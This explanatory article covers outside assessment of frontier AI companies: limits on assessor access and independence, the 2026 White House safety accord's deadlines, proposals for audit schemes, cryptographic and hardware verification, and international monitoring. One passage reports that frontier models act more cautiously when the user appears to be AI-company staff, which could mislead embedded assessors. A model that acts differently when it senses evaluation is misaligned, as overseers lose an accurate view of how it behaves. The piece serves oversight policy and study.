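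Transluce will give its complete findings, including the missing results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody besides OpenAI's management will see them. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This is useful if the committee acts on what it learns, but the public will not know what the committee read.

Apollo has a different restriction. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs, but otherwise it needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction simply because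 a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential. The right is modest, since readers learn that evidence is missing but not what it was. Still, "we found no sign of sabotage" is much easier to interpret if Apollo can add that it never saw the relevant logs. Apollo may soon need to use this right. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the narrower access could leave Apollo unable to answer its main questions.

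### Whether the assessors are independent

METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. METR spends this credit on research, so it gives METR less reason to please a company than a fee would.

Friendship may influence assessors more than money does. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

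But Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because too many documents are as useless to them as none. Assessors need to talk to staff to learn what the documents leave out, but they may grow too sympathetic if they spend months with them. Rotating assessors would help, as would banning them from taking a job at the company soon afterwards. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

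A model's behaviour can also mislead an assessor. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. When the user appeared to work at an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An embedded assessor who uses a company's computers and internal tools may look exactly like an employee, and so might see better behaviour than customers do.

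### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed a four-point agreement with the White House. It covers internal controls, staff with the authority to keep models from hacking into systems, outside evaluation, and a review of each company's progress by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it.

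The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly which technical safety controls it will build, and when |
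| 31 January 2027 | Set its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The promise to hire an external auditor does not define how independent the auditor must be, so a company could choose a firm that also sells it other services. It also does not define how much access the auditor must have, so an auditor with Apollo's task at OpenAI and one who reads only public documents would both count. The promise sets no deadline for finishing the work.

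The accord also doesn't specify a standard for the audit. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed rules that other auditors use too, so "passed" means roughly the same thing at any company. Krywko reports that nobody has such a standard for a rigorous AI audit. Under the accord, each company writes its own minimum standards for its controls, and its auditor starts a month before those standards are due.

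The deadlines are still useful. All six companies have publicly promised to have an auditor by a certain date, so a journalist can ask each of them in January who its auditor is and what the auditor is allowed to see.

### Proposals for something firmer

The accord is one of many schemes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys proposals from US states, Congress, the executive branch and industry. The organisation sorts them by type in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026):

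- independent audits of particular uses of AI, such as hiring
- private organisations that certify models against specific claims or requirements
- a single independent or semi-independent testing body
- a government body that approves systems before their release
- assessors embedded in AI companies

How much control a company has over its assessment depends on who does the assessing. If several private organisations issue certificates and the company picks one, the organisations have a reason to be lenient. A single testing body removes that incentive, but no competitor would be there to catch a danger it missed. A government body can require access by law, which no embedded assessor can do today, but it would have to compete with AI companies for experts.

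The Center warns that a badly designed scheme could do more to protect AI companies than people. A company that has passed a weak audit can cite it to customers, investors and courts. Assessment is also technically difficult, whichever institution does it. The Center points out that it is hard to build tests that measure what assessors want them to, and that experts agree on little about the key risks or how they might arise.

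With a published scale, readers would at least know how far to trust an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage of the nonprofit AVERI and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first is close to what outside testers already do with limited time and access. The fourth would require continuous checks that work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough for an international treaty. METR's November assessment was unusually deep, but it relied on records that Anthropic supplied, so it is far from the fourth level. If the accord required companies to publish the level of their audits, the six audits would be much easier to compare.

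### What a mechanical check could take over

Some of what METR and the others now take on trust does not need anyone's judgement.

| Question | Could a mechanical check settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is the model that the assessor tested the one customers use? | Yes, with attestation or a commitment to the weights |
| Did an unreleased model really get the reported benchmark score? | Yes, if the company recorded the run and allows a replay or supplies a proof |
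| Has anyone changed the redacted evidence since the assessor saw it? | Yes, if the assessor published a commitment to it at the time |
| Is the company improving its models twice as fast as before? | Only after people agree on the index, the models and the method of analysis |
| How much of the speed-up is due to AI? | No, because nobody can run the same year again without AI |
| Does a redaction hide a trade secret or an embarrassment? | No, because someone has to read the passage and decide |
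| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | No, because the answer depends on what people are willing to risk, and for what benefit |

Printing a cryptographic commitment to the unredacted assessment in the public version would take almost no effort. Anthropic could release the redacted details once they had lost their commercial value, perhaps in two years, and anyone could then confirm that METR had relied on those same details. Even if Anthropic never agreed to release them, a court or regulator that obtained the full text could confirm that it was genuine.

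Checking the scores would take more work, because the company would have to run its benchmarks in a repeatable way. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. Such checks would let assessors spend less of their limited time questioning whether the scores are genuine and more interpreting them.

People would still need to assess the last rows of the table. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same evidence and agreed that the risk was low, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold. More reliable numbers would not have settled the disagreement, because the indicator was so close to two.

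### When neither side trusts the other

METR can do useful work with records from Anthropic because it has some reason to think they are honest. To falsify them, Anthropic's staff would have to lie to people they had worked with for several weeks, and the false record might later come out in court. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development could not rely on these deterrents. Neither would accept the other's report or an assessor the other had chosen, and neither would let foreign inspectors copy its models.

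*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, considers how such governments could check each other. Its example is a rule against widely deploying a powerful model until someone has evaluated its risks to international security and found them manageable. The paper identifies six largely independent ways to check AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

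Attestation requires everyone to trust the chip's manufacturer. A separate device avoids this weakness because the two governments could design it together and each inspect it. The device might record hashes of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors could later pick records at random and have the work replayed in a sealed room to check whether it matches the declaration without learning what the model contains.

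Using several approaches is better than using one because a cheat has to defeat them all. If each of the six approaches had only a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it one time in 64. That figure is optimistic because the same mistake could defeat more than one approach. A state that secretly controlled the factory making both kinds of monitoring device could also disable both.

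Baker and colleagues say that many of the hardware technologies still have to be built or stress-tested, and would need safeguards against abuse, since a device that monitors a rival's chips could also be used to spy on the rival. Approaches that rely on people need less new technology. Weapons inspectors have interviewed scientists for decades, though a scientist who fears for their family may not tell the truth.

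Even when monitoring devices work, they can only reveal what happens in data centres that a state has declared. To find a hidden one, other governments will still need an engineer who is willing to talk, or their own spies.
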